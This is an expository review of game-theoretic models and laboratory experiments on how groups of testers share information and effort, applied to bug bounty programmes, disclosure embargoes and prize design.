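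In the example, the paper constructs a Nash equilibrium in which 20 failures are possible. Each tester does ten tests, as she would alone, and then reveals her results by continuing or stopping. If one departs from this plan earlier, the other tests forever, so the one who departed can learn nothing more from the other's behavior. The expected gain is about $45,500. This equilibrium is unreasonable because a tester who sees the other pause should conclude that the other's tests have failed. In the earlier version of the paper, Renault and colleagues show that for some values, equilibria of this kind reach about 2.3 times the efficient amount of testing.

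The efficient number of tests is based only on the testers' own income. A developer who pays nothing for weeks in which testers find nothing, or a user who would be harmed by a missed flaw, might want testing to continue well beyond that number. If the product has flaws the testers can find (a "good" product in their sense), the probability of missing them all is 10.7% after 10 tests, 6.9% after 12 and 0.5% after 24.

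### Testers who can also talk

Competing researchers sometimes know each other and could ask about each other's results. *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2015) adds this possibility to a very similar game. Both players choose at the same time, and before each choice they can send each other messages that don't directly affect payoffs and need not be true.

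Honest reporting is easy to sustain. A tester who has made a find already knows that the target is good, so she loses nothing by reporting it. A tester who falsely claims a find harms herself, because the other tester will believe the question is settled, keep testing forever and report nothing more that she could learn from. Heidhues and colleagues prove in the 2012 working version that every equilibrium with public results has a counterpart with private results and honest communication that leads to the same tests and outcomes.

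Therefore, if the testers honestly share their results after every test, they free ride as they do when results are public. They can do better by agreeing to say nothing for a while. In the example, both would test for six weeks, for the efficient total of 12 tests, and only then tell each other whether they had found anything. Until then, each learns only from her own failures, so her belief falls more slowly than it would if she also heard about the other tester's.

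The researcher might still be tempted to take a week off partway through and let the other tester do the work. Heidhues and colleagues consider two ways of deterring her. In one, if she takes the week off, he concludes that she already knew the product was good, and he tests forever without telling her anything. This deters her at any starting belief above 25%, the level at which the immediate expected return justifies testing, and at some below it, so it works at the example's 50%. But his conclusion is hard to defend, since a tester who knew the product was good would have no reason to take a week off.

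The other deterrent relies on the more natural conclusion that a tester who pauses has found nothing. The two then share their results at once and continue as in the public case, so the tester who paused loses the benefits of the agreement. This is certain to work only if she is optimistic enough at the start that testing is worthwhile on its own in every week until the results come out. In the example, the paper's condition requires a starting belief of roughly 60%. At 50% the argument narrowly fails, because her belief has fallen to 24.7% before the sixth test.

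This model fits several features of security work. A researcher can often prove a find by demonstrating the exploit, and Heidhues and colleagues note that their agreements still work when finds can be proved. The delayed exchange also works in larger groups if the chance of success in each period is low, and having more testers makes it workable for a wider range of starting beliefs. The published version's main result also requires a low chance of success.

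Free riding is hard to prevent because players can stop and come back later. Heidhues and colleagues point out that if players who stopped could never resume, they could easily achieve the efficient outcome through honest communication. A tester could no longer take a week off and return when the other had found something. She would have to either run one test herself and learn from two, or leave altogether, which is the same choice that a team faces. An invitation-only exercise might impose such a rule, but a public bounty programme could hardly do so.

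### Effort that nobody can see

On many programmes, testers cannot tell who else is working. In *Collaborating*, Bonatti and Hörner (2011) study people who work on a joint project of uncertain length and outcome and cannot observe each other's effort. Everyone sees a success and benefits from it. The nearest counterpart in security is a group of volunteers who each audit, in their own time, a library they all use.

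In Bonatti and Hörner's model, free riding both reduces and delays effort, because each person can leave the work for later in the hope that somebody else will finish it first. Effort dwindles over time but never stops before the project succeeds, and larger teams take longer to succeed. Deadlines help because they remove the option of working later, but better monitoring does not necessarily help.

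That last finding seems to conflict with the model of Renault and colleagues, in which visible work encourages more work. The results differ because observers in Bonatti and Hörner's model already know the outcome, so nobody can use extra effort to suggest a secret success. In Renault and colleagues' model, the observer is still trying to infer the outcome. Seeing who is working can also make it easier to leave the work to them.

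### One tester who knows more at the start

One tester's visible effort can encourage another even when results are public, if one of them has other private knowledge. *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (Dong, 2016) adapts the two-player model of Keller and colleagues by giving one player an imperfect private hint about the target. For example, a researcher might have an impression of a product's quality because she once worked on its code. The second tester knows that she has an impression, but not whether it makes her optimistic or pessimistic.

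At some point as failures accumulate, an optimistic researcher would continue, but a pessimistic one would stop if the second tester knew what she thought. The pessimist can pass for an optimist by continuing, and in Dong's equilibrium she sometimes does. Suppose the second tester thinks the researcher is equally likely to be optimistic or pessimistic, and a pessimist would give up during a given week with probability 20%. If the researcher is still working at the end of that week, the probability that she is an optimist rises to 56%, leaving aside what the week's failures show.

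His growing confidence in her judgement offsets the bad news from the tests, and he works more over time even though nobody has found anything. Each failure makes further testing less attractive to the pessimistic researcher, so she will keep bluffing only if he contributes more. This can continue until her belief reaches the point at which a team would stop. In the symmetric model on which Dong builds, the testers never behave this way.

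The equilibrium exists only if the hint is informative enough and the researcher is likely enough to be pessimistic. Dong also finds that if a planner had the hint and it was precise enough, giving it to only one player would produce higher total welfare on average than giving it to both. The pessimistic researcher and the second tester both benefit from the extra work. An optimistic researcher loses some help, because the second tester works less than he would if he knew her opinion, but she is confident enough that his results would have taught her little.

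Dong's evidence comes from farming. Bandiera and Rasul found that experienced farmers in Mozambique were more likely to adopt a new crop and that their decisions depended less on what others did. Conley and Udry found that novice farmers in Ghana responded more strongly to news about a fertiliser. Both findings are consistent with the model, but Dong acknowledges that they also fit a simpler one in which farmers with better information do not look ahead. Neither study distinguishes the encouragement effect from this explanation.

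### Immediate publication, embargoes and records of activity

None of these papers studies the disclosure of security flaws, so applying them to disclosure rules requires inference. They all assume that one tester's find does not reduce another's reward. They also assume that a successful tester stays, which a bounty hunter may not do.

**Immediate publication.** If the two testers publish every result immediately, the public model applies and they stop after ten failures, two fewer than the efficient number. Publishing only the finds would have the same effect if everybody could see who was working, because an active tester's silence would show that he had failed. This inference depends on finds being conclusive. If they are inconclusive, the encouragement effect described in the previous section could add a little testing. However, immediate publication keeps the two from testing a bad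 product for too long, which matters most when tests are expensive.

Heidhues and colleagues' model suggests that an embargo on results can increase testing to the efficient level, but only if it ends at about the right time, which in the example is after six weeks. If the results came out after two weeks, the testers would be back in the public case with most of the work still to do. If the results stayed secret indefinitely and neither tester could learn anything from the other's activity, each would continue alone for ten weeks, for a total of 20 tests.

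The length of a real embargo usually depends on how long the developer needs to fix the flaw, which has no particular connection with when testers should stop. An embargo also normally covers only discoveries, while in the model both testers keep their failures secret too. The inference also depends on the testers starting out optimistic and on the product not changing while they wait.

Researchers could also pause testing just before a known publication date. The formula for p*_n gives the minimum belief at which a tester should do one more test when another tester is about to reveal n results. This minimum is 10.6% if the other tester has no results to reveal, 17.3% if he has five and 21.8% if he has ten. A researcher with a belief of 15% would therefore continue in the first case and wait in the other two. This calculation assumes that there are two testers, that finds are conclusive and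 that the researcher's actions do not affect the publication date.

A developer could publish a record of who is testing which component while keeping the results confidential. Under the model of Renault and colleagues, this should lead to at least as much testing as immediate publication would, with between 12 and 24 failures in the example's pure equilibria. This arrangement carries the greatest risk of too much testing of all those considered here, because the paper's upper bound on failures grows with the number of players. With five testers, the bound would be five times the efficient number.

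The record would have to show real work. A test can persuade the other tester because it costs $2,000, and someone who had failed would often not think it worth the money. That reasoning does not apply to an unverified claim to still be looking, which costs nothing to make. Logs from a test server that the developer runs would be harder to fake.

The result also depends on discrete time, in which testers can change what they are doing only at intervals. Renault and colleagues regard this assumption as critical, but say that the alternating moves and the restriction to two players can be relaxed without much effect on the general conclusions. If testers could start and stop as fast as they liked, they could use the pattern of starts and stops as a code to tell each other their results without losing anything. A detailed enough activity log might allow the same thing, which would put the testers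 in the situation that Heidhues and colleagues describe.

If testers publish their results promptly, Bonatti and Hörner's findings give little reason to expect much from an activity record, and a deadline looks more promising. Dong's model suggests an exception. A developer could give one tester the source code or the notes from an internal audit, tell the others that she has them, and let everybody see how much she works. The others could then learn something from her persistence that they could not learn from the published results. This inference holds only if the material is informative and the others gain, or at least lose nothing, from her success.

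A bounty for the first report removes that last condition, because the second tester may take her continued testing as a sign that she has already claimed the flaw he hoped to report.

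## Models in which only the first finder is paid

In the models described so far, the researcher loses nothing when the second tester succeeds. If a bounty is paid only for the first report, the second tester's success can leave her with nothing more to earn from the product.

### One flaw and one reward

Suppose a product contains a single flaw and the developer will pay V for it. Each of k people searches once and independently finds the flaw with probability q. If several people find it, the developer pays one of them at random, who represents the first to report.

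The chance that at least one person finds the flaw is 1 − (1 − q)^k. In that case exactly one person collects the reward, and it is equally likely to be any of the k. Each searcher's chance of payment is therefore

[1 − (1 − q)^k] / k.

Multiplying this by V gives the highest cost at which a search is worth making. The table uses q = 0.3 and V = $10,000. It also covers identical attempts, where everyone uses the same method and so all succeed or all fail. Additional searches then don't raise the chance of finding the flaw, and each person's chance of payment is q/k.

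| Searchers | Independent: highest worthwhile cost | Independent: chance of a find | Identical: highest worthwhile cost | Identical: chance of a find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | 30% | $3,000 | 30% |
| 5 | $1,660 | 83% | $600 | 30% |
| 10 | $970 | 97% | $300 | 30% |

The developer gets the higher detection rates only if people still choose to search. Suppose a search costs each person $2,000. Three people with independent methods can expect to cover their costs, and together they find the flaw 66% of the time, but a fourth would lower everyone's expected reward to $1,900. If everyone uses the same method, only one person can search and expect to cover the cost. The overlap between real testers' findings, discussed in a later section, therefore affects both how much a group finds and how many people the reward can induce to search.

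A single reward also changes the value of waiting. Suppose the flaw exists with probability 0.5, a search costs $1,250, and the second tester is about to search. If the developer paid every finder in full, the researcher would expect to gain $250 by searching now and about $260 by waiting and searching only if he succeeded, so she would free ride. With a single reward, she expects to gain $25 by searching alongside him. She gains nothing by waiting, because the reward is gone if he succeeds, and if he fails, the flaw is too unlikely to exist for a search to be worth the cost.

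Silence from another researcher who has searched also lowers the value of her own attempt. That attempt is worth $1,500 if nobody has searched before her and about $1,240 if he has searched once and published his failure. If he has searched and she has heard nothing, it is worth only $1,050, because he may already have claimed the reward. In Renault and colleagues' model, by contrast, the possibility of an undisclosed success kept a tester optimistic.

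### How many people choose to search

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, use the same payment rule but let people differ in what a search costs them. Each person knows her own cost and only the general distribution of everyone else's. In equilibrium, people search if their cost is below a threshold c*, which solves

c* = V[1 − (1 − qF(c*))^n] / [nF(c*)].

Here n is the number of people invited and F(c*) is the probability that a person's cost is at or below the threshold. The fraction is the chance that somebody finds the flaw divided by the expected number of searchers, as in the simpler calculation.

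Inviting more people lowers the cost threshold for searching, because each person expects more competition. More invitations usually still raise the chance of a find, but not always. In one of Gersbach and colleagues' examples, most people's costs are close to the full value of the prize and anyone who searches is certain to succeed. The chance of a find is 31.1% with two people invited and 29.2% with four, and it begins to rise again with five. The chance falls because many people have costs just below the threshold, so a small drop in the threshold excludes many of them. This cannot happen if the flaw is hard enough to find, since rivals are then less likely to take the prize.

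Even an unlimited crowd may miss the flaw. As n grows, the threshold falls towards the lowest cost that anyone has, and the expected number of searchers approaches a limit κ, given by

lowest cost = V(1 − e^(−qκ)) / κ.

As the developer invites more people, the chance of a find approaches 1 − e^(−qκ), where q is the chance that one person's search succeeds and κ is the limit of the average number of people who search. In another of the paper's examples, rescaled to a $10,000 prize, search costs are spread evenly between $2,500 and $12,500, and q = 0.5. The chance of a find is 48% with ten people invited, 74% with a hundred and 79% with a thousand. It never reaches 80%, because the average number of people who search never exceeds about 3.2. With q = 0.3, as in the table above, and a lowest cost of $2,000, the limit is 58%.

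The limit exists because searchers as a group will not put in effort worth more than the reward they expect. It disappears if some people would search without a reward, for instance because they enjoy the work or want the experience, since a large enough crowd will then almost certainly find the flaw. Such people probably exist, because bug hunters told Akgul and colleagues that learning was among the main benefits of the work, but they may not be looking at a particular product.

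This model leaves out most of what earlier sections examined. It assumes that people search once or not at all, know that the flaw exists, and cannot respond to anyone's results. It describes the decision to join a programme better than the decision to stay in it after several weeks.

### Paid searchers and planted flaws

Many developers also have staff or contractors looking for flaws. Gersbach and colleagues model such a person as an expert who always searches and competes for the prize on the same terms as everyone else. Her presence lowers the outsiders' chance of payment, so fewer of them search. Whether the developer gains depends on how likely she is to find the flaw. In the example where two outsiders find the flaw 31.1% of the time, adding an expert with an 11% chance of success lowers the overall chance of finding it to 29.2%. An expert who is certain to succeed makes the outsiders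 unnecessary. An earlier version of the paper, *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* (2023), concluded that paid searchers can make a scheme more efficient even though fewer outsiders search.

The deterrent is stronger if the developer keeps the prize whenever its own expert succeeds. Microsoft's policy of paying outsiders for some flaws that its staff already know about should weaken the deterrent.

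A developer can also attract searchers by planting a flaw. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) considers a developer with a limited prize budget. A reward for a real flaw may attract few people, since the flaw may not exist or may be too hard to find. The same reward for an easy planted flaw is much more likely to be paid, so it attracts more searchers, some of whom may also find the real flaw. One planted flaw is enough, because the prize money is most effective when it all goes to the easiest one.

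In their numerical example, scaled here so that one unit is $10,000, two people have search costs spread evenly between zero and $10,000. A real flaw exists with probability 0.5, each search finds it half the time, and finding it is worth $20,000 to the developer. With a $5,000 budget and no planted flaw, the developer's expected gain is about $880. Moving roughly a third of the budget to a reward for a planted flaw that every searcher finds raises the expected gain to about $1,110. It also raises the chance of discovering a real flaw, if one exists, from 12% to 21%. Planting a flaw no longer benefits the developer once the budget reaches about $9,400, because the reward for the real flaw can then attract enough people by itself.

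Searchers must be able to trust that the planted flaw exists. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the developer publish a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record the developer can open later but cannot alter. They also point out that reports of planted flaws show how many people are actively searching. Finding a planted flaw takes real work, so these reports could be a source for the record of activity discussed in the previous section.

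### Prizes for the best find

Some competitions reward the best result rather than the first. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models a contest in which each contestant makes attempts one at a time, paying for each, and each attempt produces a result of random quality. She decides when to stop without seeing her rivals' results, and the best submission wins a fixed prize. A contest for the most serious flaw in a product would have roughly this form.

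If the number of attempts is unlimited, each contestant stops after getting a result in the top Nc/W of the distribution, where N is the number of contestants, c the cost of an attempt and W the prize. With a $10,000 prize, attempts that cost $200 and five contestants, each contestant keeps trying until they get a result in the top 10%, which takes ten attempts on average. With ten contestants, each stops at a result in the top 20%, which takes five attempts on average. In both cases the contestants together spend an average of $10,000, which equals the prize, so their average profit is zero.

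When each person can make only a few attempts, competitors keep some profit, and a new rival can increase the others' effort instead of reducing it. If attempts take little effort, the new rival makes the others more selective, so they search for longer. When there are already many competitors, another rival again reduces effort. Ozdenoren and Erkurt therefore show that competition can increase effort even when nobody learns from anyone else, so the increase is not an encouragement effect. The model also assumes that every attempt produces something to submit, whereas most attempts to break a well-built product produce nothing.

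### Hidden finds and shared prizes

The developer can also decide whether to announce a find and whether to pay later finders. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, study both choices together in a model where contestants do not know whether success is possible and the developer gains nothing from a second success.

They explain the result with two people and two periods. Suppose a flaw exists with probability 0.5, a tester who works for a week finds it with probability 0.3 if it exists, and the prize is $10,000. Under a shared prize, everyone who finds the flaw by the end of the second week gets an equal part, so a lone finder gets the full $10,000. The table gives the highest weekly cost at which both testers will work in the second week, when neither knows of a find.

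| Announcement of finds | Payment | Highest weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First finder takes all | $840 |
| Immediate | Shared | $840 |
| None until the end | First finder takes all | $735 |
| None until the end | Shared | $920 |

The reason is what a tester who has failed believes about her rival. If she learns that he failed too, she becomes more pessimistic, and a second week is worth $840 to her. If he has secretly succeeded, the flaw certainly exists, and under a shared prize she still has a 30% chance of collecting $5,000, so her second week is worth $1,500. When she doesn't know his result, the average over the two possibilities is $920. If the first finder takes the whole prize, his success makes her second week worthless, and hiding it only adds the fear that she is working for nothing.

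At a weekly cost of $900, both testers therefore continue only if the developer hides finds and shares the prize. At least one of them then finds an existing flaw 76% of the time, compared with about two-thirds at best under the other rules. The chance that both find it, giving the developer a duplicate, is 26%, compared with 9% when duplicates come only from first-week ties.

Halac and colleagues prove more general versions of these results for symmetric equilibria. Announcing finds immediately is best if the first finder takes the whole prize, and paying only the first finder is best if the developer announces every find immediately. Changing both the payment rule and the announcement rule can do better, particularly when the developer values success highly. Among the schemes they consider, in which an earlier finder never gets less than a later one, the best shares the prize equally and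 announces finds once a certain number of people have succeeded. Sharing the prize and keeping finds hidden can still be better than paying only the first finder, even when contestants are free to tell each other about their successes.

Coordinated disclosure with a bounty for the first report most closely matches the least effective arrangement in the table, because the embargo hides finds and later finders earn nothing. Based on the model, a developer who keeps this payment rule should at least announce quickly that somebody has claimed a flaw, even if the details stay confidential. This advice is weaker for a product with many flaws, where a claim on one leaves other rewards available. An announcement could also tell attackers where to look.

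### Agreements that pay the losers

Testers who work together could agree to divide the gains differently. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, starts from the model of Keller and colleagues and asks how much the others should receive when one person makes a breakthrough. If they receive too much, they free ride on her effort. If the breakthrough leaves them worse off than their ordinary work would, they stay on a poor project too long for fear of losing the race. The group works efficiently when the breakthrough leaves the others exactly as well off as their ordinary work would.

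In the earlier example with five testers and conclusive finds, a good target pays each tester $8,000 a week once somebody has shown that it is good, and the client's work pays $2,000. Under Wu's rule, the first finder would keep the reward for her find, and each of the other four would from then on keep $2,000 a week from the target and pay her the remaining $6,000. With this rule, all five would test full time until their belief that the target was good fell to the team's cutoff of 2.9%.

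Wu describes a contract that gives the finder a bonus as creating an encouragement effect. This effect comes from changing how the group divides the gains, so it differs from the one Bolton and Harris named. The contract works even when people cannot observe one another's effort, as long as they know who made the breakthrough. It fails if some people are much more productive than others, because a single bonus cannot suit them all.

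A small research group might manage such an agreement, but strangers on a bounty platform would struggle to. They may also need it less, because the losers in Wu's model receive nothing when the winner takes all, whereas a bounty hunter who loses a race can return to her client and earn $2,000 a week. If the product had only one flaw, those earnings would already put her close to Wu's condition. The contract is efficient for the testers, but a developer worried about a missed flaw may want them to continue for longer.

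### Attackers and release dates

An attacker may also find the flaw before a tester does. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a firm, attackers and people willing to report, all searching for the same flaw. Each party's chance of finding it first is its own effort divided by the sum of everybody's effort and a term for the difficulty of the search. In the simplest case, searchers have equal costs, the reward is $10,000, somebody always finds the flaw, and neither attackers nor the firm search. Each of two searchers would then spend $2,500, while each of ten would spend $900.

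In the full model, a bounty diverts some attackers into reporting and lets the firm leave part of the search to outsiders. Security improves overall, but the remaining attackers may work harder. More willing reporters can make the programme less attractive to the firm, and the firm should sometimes lower the reward as their number grows. A safe harbour can also lower the firm's payoff. Under particular conditions, therefore, the terms that would attract the most testers are not the best ones for the firm.

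*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) adds the vendor's choice of when to release the software. Higher bounties make reporters work harder and win the race more often, but they also make the programme cost more. For a private programme, the best number of people to invite is smaller than the expected number of attackers. In the basic model, a vendor that benefits from offering a bounty also releases its product earlier, because outsiders will keep looking for serious flaws after the release. A tester would then face a less thoroughly checked product and could reasonably start out more confident that it is worth her time.

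Gal-Or and colleagues qualify this result, which depends on whether the vendor can check reports and deploy fixes fast enough. Automation can make patches quicker to write, but it can also add to the work of checking reports. Attackers also make silence harder for a tester to interpret, since an attacker who has found a flaw has good reason to keep it secret.

### Paying for more than the first report

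Even when only the first report of a flaw earns a bounty, one tester's work can still draw in others. If a researcher publishes one of several flaws in a product, a second tester may well come to look for the rest. But this prospect encourages the researcher only if she gains from his work, and that condition is hard to meet because he will compete with her for the remaining flaws.

Suppose one more flaw is worth $10,000 to whoever finds it first, and a researcher has a 30% chance of finding it. If she searches alone, her expected payment is $3,000. If a rival searches independently with the same chance of success, and each is equally likely to be first when both find it, her expected payment falls to $2,550. She would gain from his presence only if his earlier write-ups raised her chance of finding the flaw above about 35%. If the two always succeeded or failed together, her chance would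 have to exceed 60%.

Paying every independent finder in full would remove this loss, and anything useful in his write-ups would then benefit her. But it would raise the developer's expected bill for one flaw from about $8,300 to $15,000 with five searchers, and from about $9,700 to $30,000 with ten. A finder could also pass the details to a friend or file a second report under another name to collect a second payment.

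Splitting a fixed prize limits the total payout but doesn't restore encouragement by itself. When both testers find the flaw, each receives $5,000, which is worth the same on average as an even chance of $10,000. Halac and colleagues propose a contest that adds secrecy, which sustains testers' effort by keeping them optimistic. This doesn't restore encouragement either, because testers cannot use results they never see.

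Gersbach and colleagues find that a single prize draws in more searchers than any division of the same sum into a first prize, a second prize and so on. This does not contradict Halac and colleagues, because a lone finder would receive the whole sum under the shared prize, but receives only the first prize when the sum is divided this way, and the rest goes unspent.

The author of a published method could also be paid part of the rewards that others earn with it, though none of these papers models this. In the example, she would need about 18% of the second tester's reward to be as well off as if he had stayed away, even if his work taught her nothing. Either the developer would pay this, at an expected cost of $450, or it would come out of the second tester's reward, which would give him less reason to take part. Someone would also have to decide which finds had used her method.

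All rules that pay more people also attract more reports. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, model a searcher who divides her time between looking for possible flaws and checking whether they are real. If valid reports earn a bounty and invalid ones carry no penalty, she submits every possible flaw without checking it. According to HackerOne's own figures, which the paper cites, 54% of submissions to the platform were invalid before it began to act on the problem in 2015, and its measures cut the share to around 25%. In the paper's numerical example, four out of five possible flaws are not real. At that rate, the three valid reports that ten searchers would produce on average for one flaw would arrive with about twelve invalid ones.

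Laszka and colleagues compare three remedies for invalid reports: accepting reports only from people with a good record of accuracy, limiting how many reports each person may send, and deducting money for invalid ones. When all searchers are alike, these raise the developer's payoff by up to 70%, 55% and 69% respectively. When some searchers are worse at checking than others, the gains are 31%, 13% and 52%. Deductions then work best because each searcher can decide how much checking is worthwhile, whereas everyone must meet the same accuracy standard.

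A limit on reports must be set the most carefully, because one that is too strict also suppresses valid reports. Deductions can also discourage the long searches a programme may want, because the searcher must either spend time checking or accept a lower expected reward. If the bounty is small, she may not search at all.

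## Laboratory experiments on testing in groups

Economists have tested several of these models on people, mostly students, who earn small sums by choosing between safe and risky options. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the odds and decide what each person sees of the others' work, which nobody can do on a bounty platform. But the subjects are not looking for software flaws, so the results apply to security testing only by analogy.

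People often stop too soon even when they work alone. In *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, Hudja had subjects play a single-person version of the model with conclusive finds. They responded as predicted to changes in the starting belief, the safe income and the discount factor, but commonly gave up earlier than they should have. Hudja found some support for three explanations: risk aversion, slowness to revise beliefs and a distorted sense of probabilities. A group that tests less than the theory predicts may therefore not be free riding. To detect free riding, an experimenter has to compare people who can learn from others with people who face the same choice but can't.

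### Free riding when results are public

Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, gave 52 students a choice between a sure payment and three draws from an urn. Each red ball paid $5 and each blue ball nothing, and nobody knew the share of red balls. The students worked in pairs. Both partners chose at the same time, saw the results of any draws, and then chose once more. Each student played 20 rounds, and the experimenters paid for one round, chosen at random. Students earned $23 on average.

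The sure payment was $4, $8 or $12, and both students knew each other's amount. If every share of red balls is equally likely, three draws are worth $7.50 on average, so a student with $4 should draw and a student with $12 should not. For a student with $8, the choice depends on her partner's amount. Drawing costs her 50 cents in the first period, but what she learns is worth $1.25 in the second, so she should draw if her partner has $12 and so will not draw. If her partner has $4 and will draw anyway, her own draws add only about 14 cents' worth of information, so she should wait.

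Students with $8 drew 47% of the time when their partner had $12, and 22% of the time when their partner had $4. The predictions were 100% and 0%. The students had the same sure payment and the same kind of urn in both cases, so the 25-percentage-point difference is good evidence that they relied on their partners' draws. As predicted, students with $4 nearly always drew (95%) and students with $12 almost never did (2%).

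More than half of the students with $8 failed to draw when they should have. Boyce and colleagues conclude that people undervalue information, since somebody who valued it but ignored her partner would have drawn in both cases. Alternatively, the students may have disliked not knowing the odds. This might explain why they drew so little, but it doesn't explain as easily why their partner's payment mattered.

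*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) used the full model of Keller and colleagues, with groups of two or three people who could change their choice every second until the game ended at an unpredictable time. In some groups the risky option had the same quality for everyone, while in the control groups the quality of each person's risky option was independent, so she could learn nothing about it from the others' results.

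In the equilibrium with the highest average payoff, everyone uses the lone tester's cutoff in both kinds of group, and the only difference is that people learn faster when the quality is shared. But participants tested less when it was shared, and significantly less at the beliefs where the model predicts free riding. They also earned more than the control groups, which suggests that they used one another's results.

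They did not stick to a cutoff either. They switched back and forth more often than the control groups and spent more time with exactly one person testing, much as in the equilibria where testers take turns. These differences tended to be larger in pairs than in groups of three, which is surprising because, in the model, the incentive to free-ride grows with the number of people testing.

### Groups that continue longer than predicted

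Kwon (2020) also adapted Keller and colleagues' model, but designed the game so subjects could work out the correct belief with almost no arithmetic. According to the abstract for the University of Melbourne's *Experimental Economics Seminar*, the prediction was that a group would generate no more information than one person. The earlier example with conclusive finds gave the same result.

Brütt (2025) reports in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* that Kwon's groups kept testing at more pessimistic beliefs than predicted and so generated more information than individuals did. Such persistence could matter a good deal in security. If the five testers in the earlier example continued until their belief fell to 5% instead of 10%, their chance of abandoning a good target would fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 19.

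The encouragement effect is not an obvious explanation for Kwon's result, because it would make a group generate more information than one person, and the model predicts that a group will not. Mistaken arithmetic is also unlikely, given the design. The subjects may have wanted to do their share or help the others, but the result alone does not establish either motive.

### Ruling out places to look

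In these experiments, as in most of the earlier models, a failed test is bad news for everyone, but it can encourage the next searcher if people know that a flaw exists and are trying to locate it. Suppose a service has leaked data and the fault must be in one of four components, each equally likely. If a researcher examines one thoroughly and finds nothing, the probability that the fault is in any given one of the others rises from 25% to 33%. A second tester who had thought the search wasn't worth his time may now join.

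In *Exploration in Teams and the Encouragement Effect*, Von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen (2020) model testing in groups as a search for a treasure hidden in one of four chests. Two players take turns, and each may open one chest, at a cost of 300 points for the first player and 200 for the second. If either finds the treasure, both receive its full value.

With four chests left, the second player should search if the treasure is worth at least 800 points. With three left, 600 is enough. If the treasure is worth 700, he will therefore search only if the first player has already opened an empty chest. Her own search has a one in four chance of success, which is worth 175 points to her, less than her cost of 300. But if she fails, he will search too. The chance that she fails and he succeeds is 3/4 × 1/3, or one in four, which is worth another 175 points to her. The total of 350 exceeds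 her cost, so she should search.

This is an encouragement effect in the sense used by Bolton and Harris, except that the first player benefits from the treasure the second may find as well as from what he may learn. The theory also predicts, unusually, that she should search when the treasure is worth 700 but not when it is worth 1,000, because at 1,000 the second player will search anyway and she can free-ride. At 1,400 she should search, because the expected value of her own search exceeds its cost. At 500 neither should search.

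To test this, von Essen and colleagues recruited participants through laboratories in Aarhus, Helsinki and Oslo. The 430 people who completed the study each played 32 rounds with changing partners. Some played a control game in which every chest held a quarter of the treasure's value, so opening one produced the same value on average as in the main game but gave the next player no information. The highest scorer in each role won $13.68, and participants earned an average of $7 on top of a participation fee.

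Participants opened chests 63% of the time in the treasure hunt and 39% in the control game, a difference of 24 percentage points with a standard error of about 2. The table shows how often second players opened a chest, calculated from the paper's regression estimates. The treasure hunt figures leave out rounds in which the first player had already found the treasure.

| Treasure value | Hunt: first player did not search | Hunt: first player searched and failed | Control: first player did not open a chest | Control: first player opened a chest | Effect of information (points) |
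|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 69% | 10% | 17% | 23 |
| 700 | 41% | 89% | 7% | 32% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 94% | 70% | 83% | 19 |
| 1,400 | 69% | 92% | 86% | 84% | 25 |

The last column is the rise in the treasure hunt minus the rise in the control game, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points. In the control game, the first player's choice gave the second player no useful information, so von Essen and colleagues attribute the rise there to concern for the other person. At a treasure value of 700, this rise was 28 points among participants classed as prosocial on a questionnaire and 13 points among those classed as individualistic. The effect of information appeared in both groups, but it was not statistically significant for the individualistic participants at a value of 1,000.

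Second players clearly responded to the empty chest, but not exactly as the theory predicts. Self-interested players who never made mistakes would have responded only when the treasure was worth 700 points. When it was worth 500, 69% searched after the first player failed, although a one in three chance of 500 points is worth less than the 200 points a search cost. About 20% paid to open another chest even after the treasure had been found.

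There is weaker evidence that first players searched to draw the second player in. They opened chests about 66% of the time in the treasure hunt, compared with 32% in the control game, which fits this motive. But they searched more often as the treasure grew, without the drop between 700 and 1,000 that would have been the clearest sign of strategic behaviour. Von Essen and colleagues then extended their model to allow for mistakes and concern for others. The extended model fits the data better, but they added it after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

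Like Klein and Rady's model of opposed targets, the treasure hunt fits a known crash or intrusion better than a new product, which may contain no flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of the four components contains a single flaw. If a researcher searches one component and rules it out, the probability for each of the others rises only from 12.5% to 14.3%. If her search had only a 30% chance of catching a flaw there, the probability rises to 13.0%. The second tester must also know which component the researcher searched, so the researcher would have to publish her unsuccessful search.

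### When partners can see each other's effort

Brütt tested whether people work harder when their partner can see how much they do. The experiment ran online from September to November 2020 with 384 students from the University of Amsterdam's subject pool. They worked in pairs on projects that had a 50% chance of being good. In each of a round's two stages, each student chose an effort level e between 0 and 1, at a cost of 2e² euros. A breakthrough paid both partners €13 and ended the project.

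Half of the students worked on a joint project, and half worked on separate projects whose quality was independent. In each stage, a good joint project produced a breakthrough with a probability equal to the partners' average effort. A good separate project did so with a probability equal to half its owner's effort, and one breakthrough was enough to pay both partners. In each half, some students saw their partner's first-stage effort before the second stage.

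The theory predicts that partners on a joint project will put in less first-stage effort when they can see each other's effort. If both choose an effort of 50% and fail, each should then put the probability that the project is good at 33% and choose an effort of 54% in the second stage. If one partner had visibly chosen 100% instead, their failure would lower the other's belief to 20% and his effort to about 33%. If he couldn't see the extra effort, he would still choose 54%. This is the discouragement effect, in which people test less because their visible failures would make others pessimistic and lead those others to put in less effort later.

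When the projects are separate, he learns nothing about his project from her failures, so this reason no longer applies. But her failures make her less likely to succeed later, which gives him slightly more reason to work. Visibility should therefore raise first-stage effort a little.

| Project and effort | First stage: predicted | First stage: observed | Second stage: predicted | Second stage: observed |
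|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, hidden | 34% | 61% | 65% | 34% |
| Joint, visible | 10% | 71% | 77% | 27% |
| Separate, hidden | 47% | 50% | 61% | 39% |
| Separate, visible | 50% | 57% | 61% | 39% |

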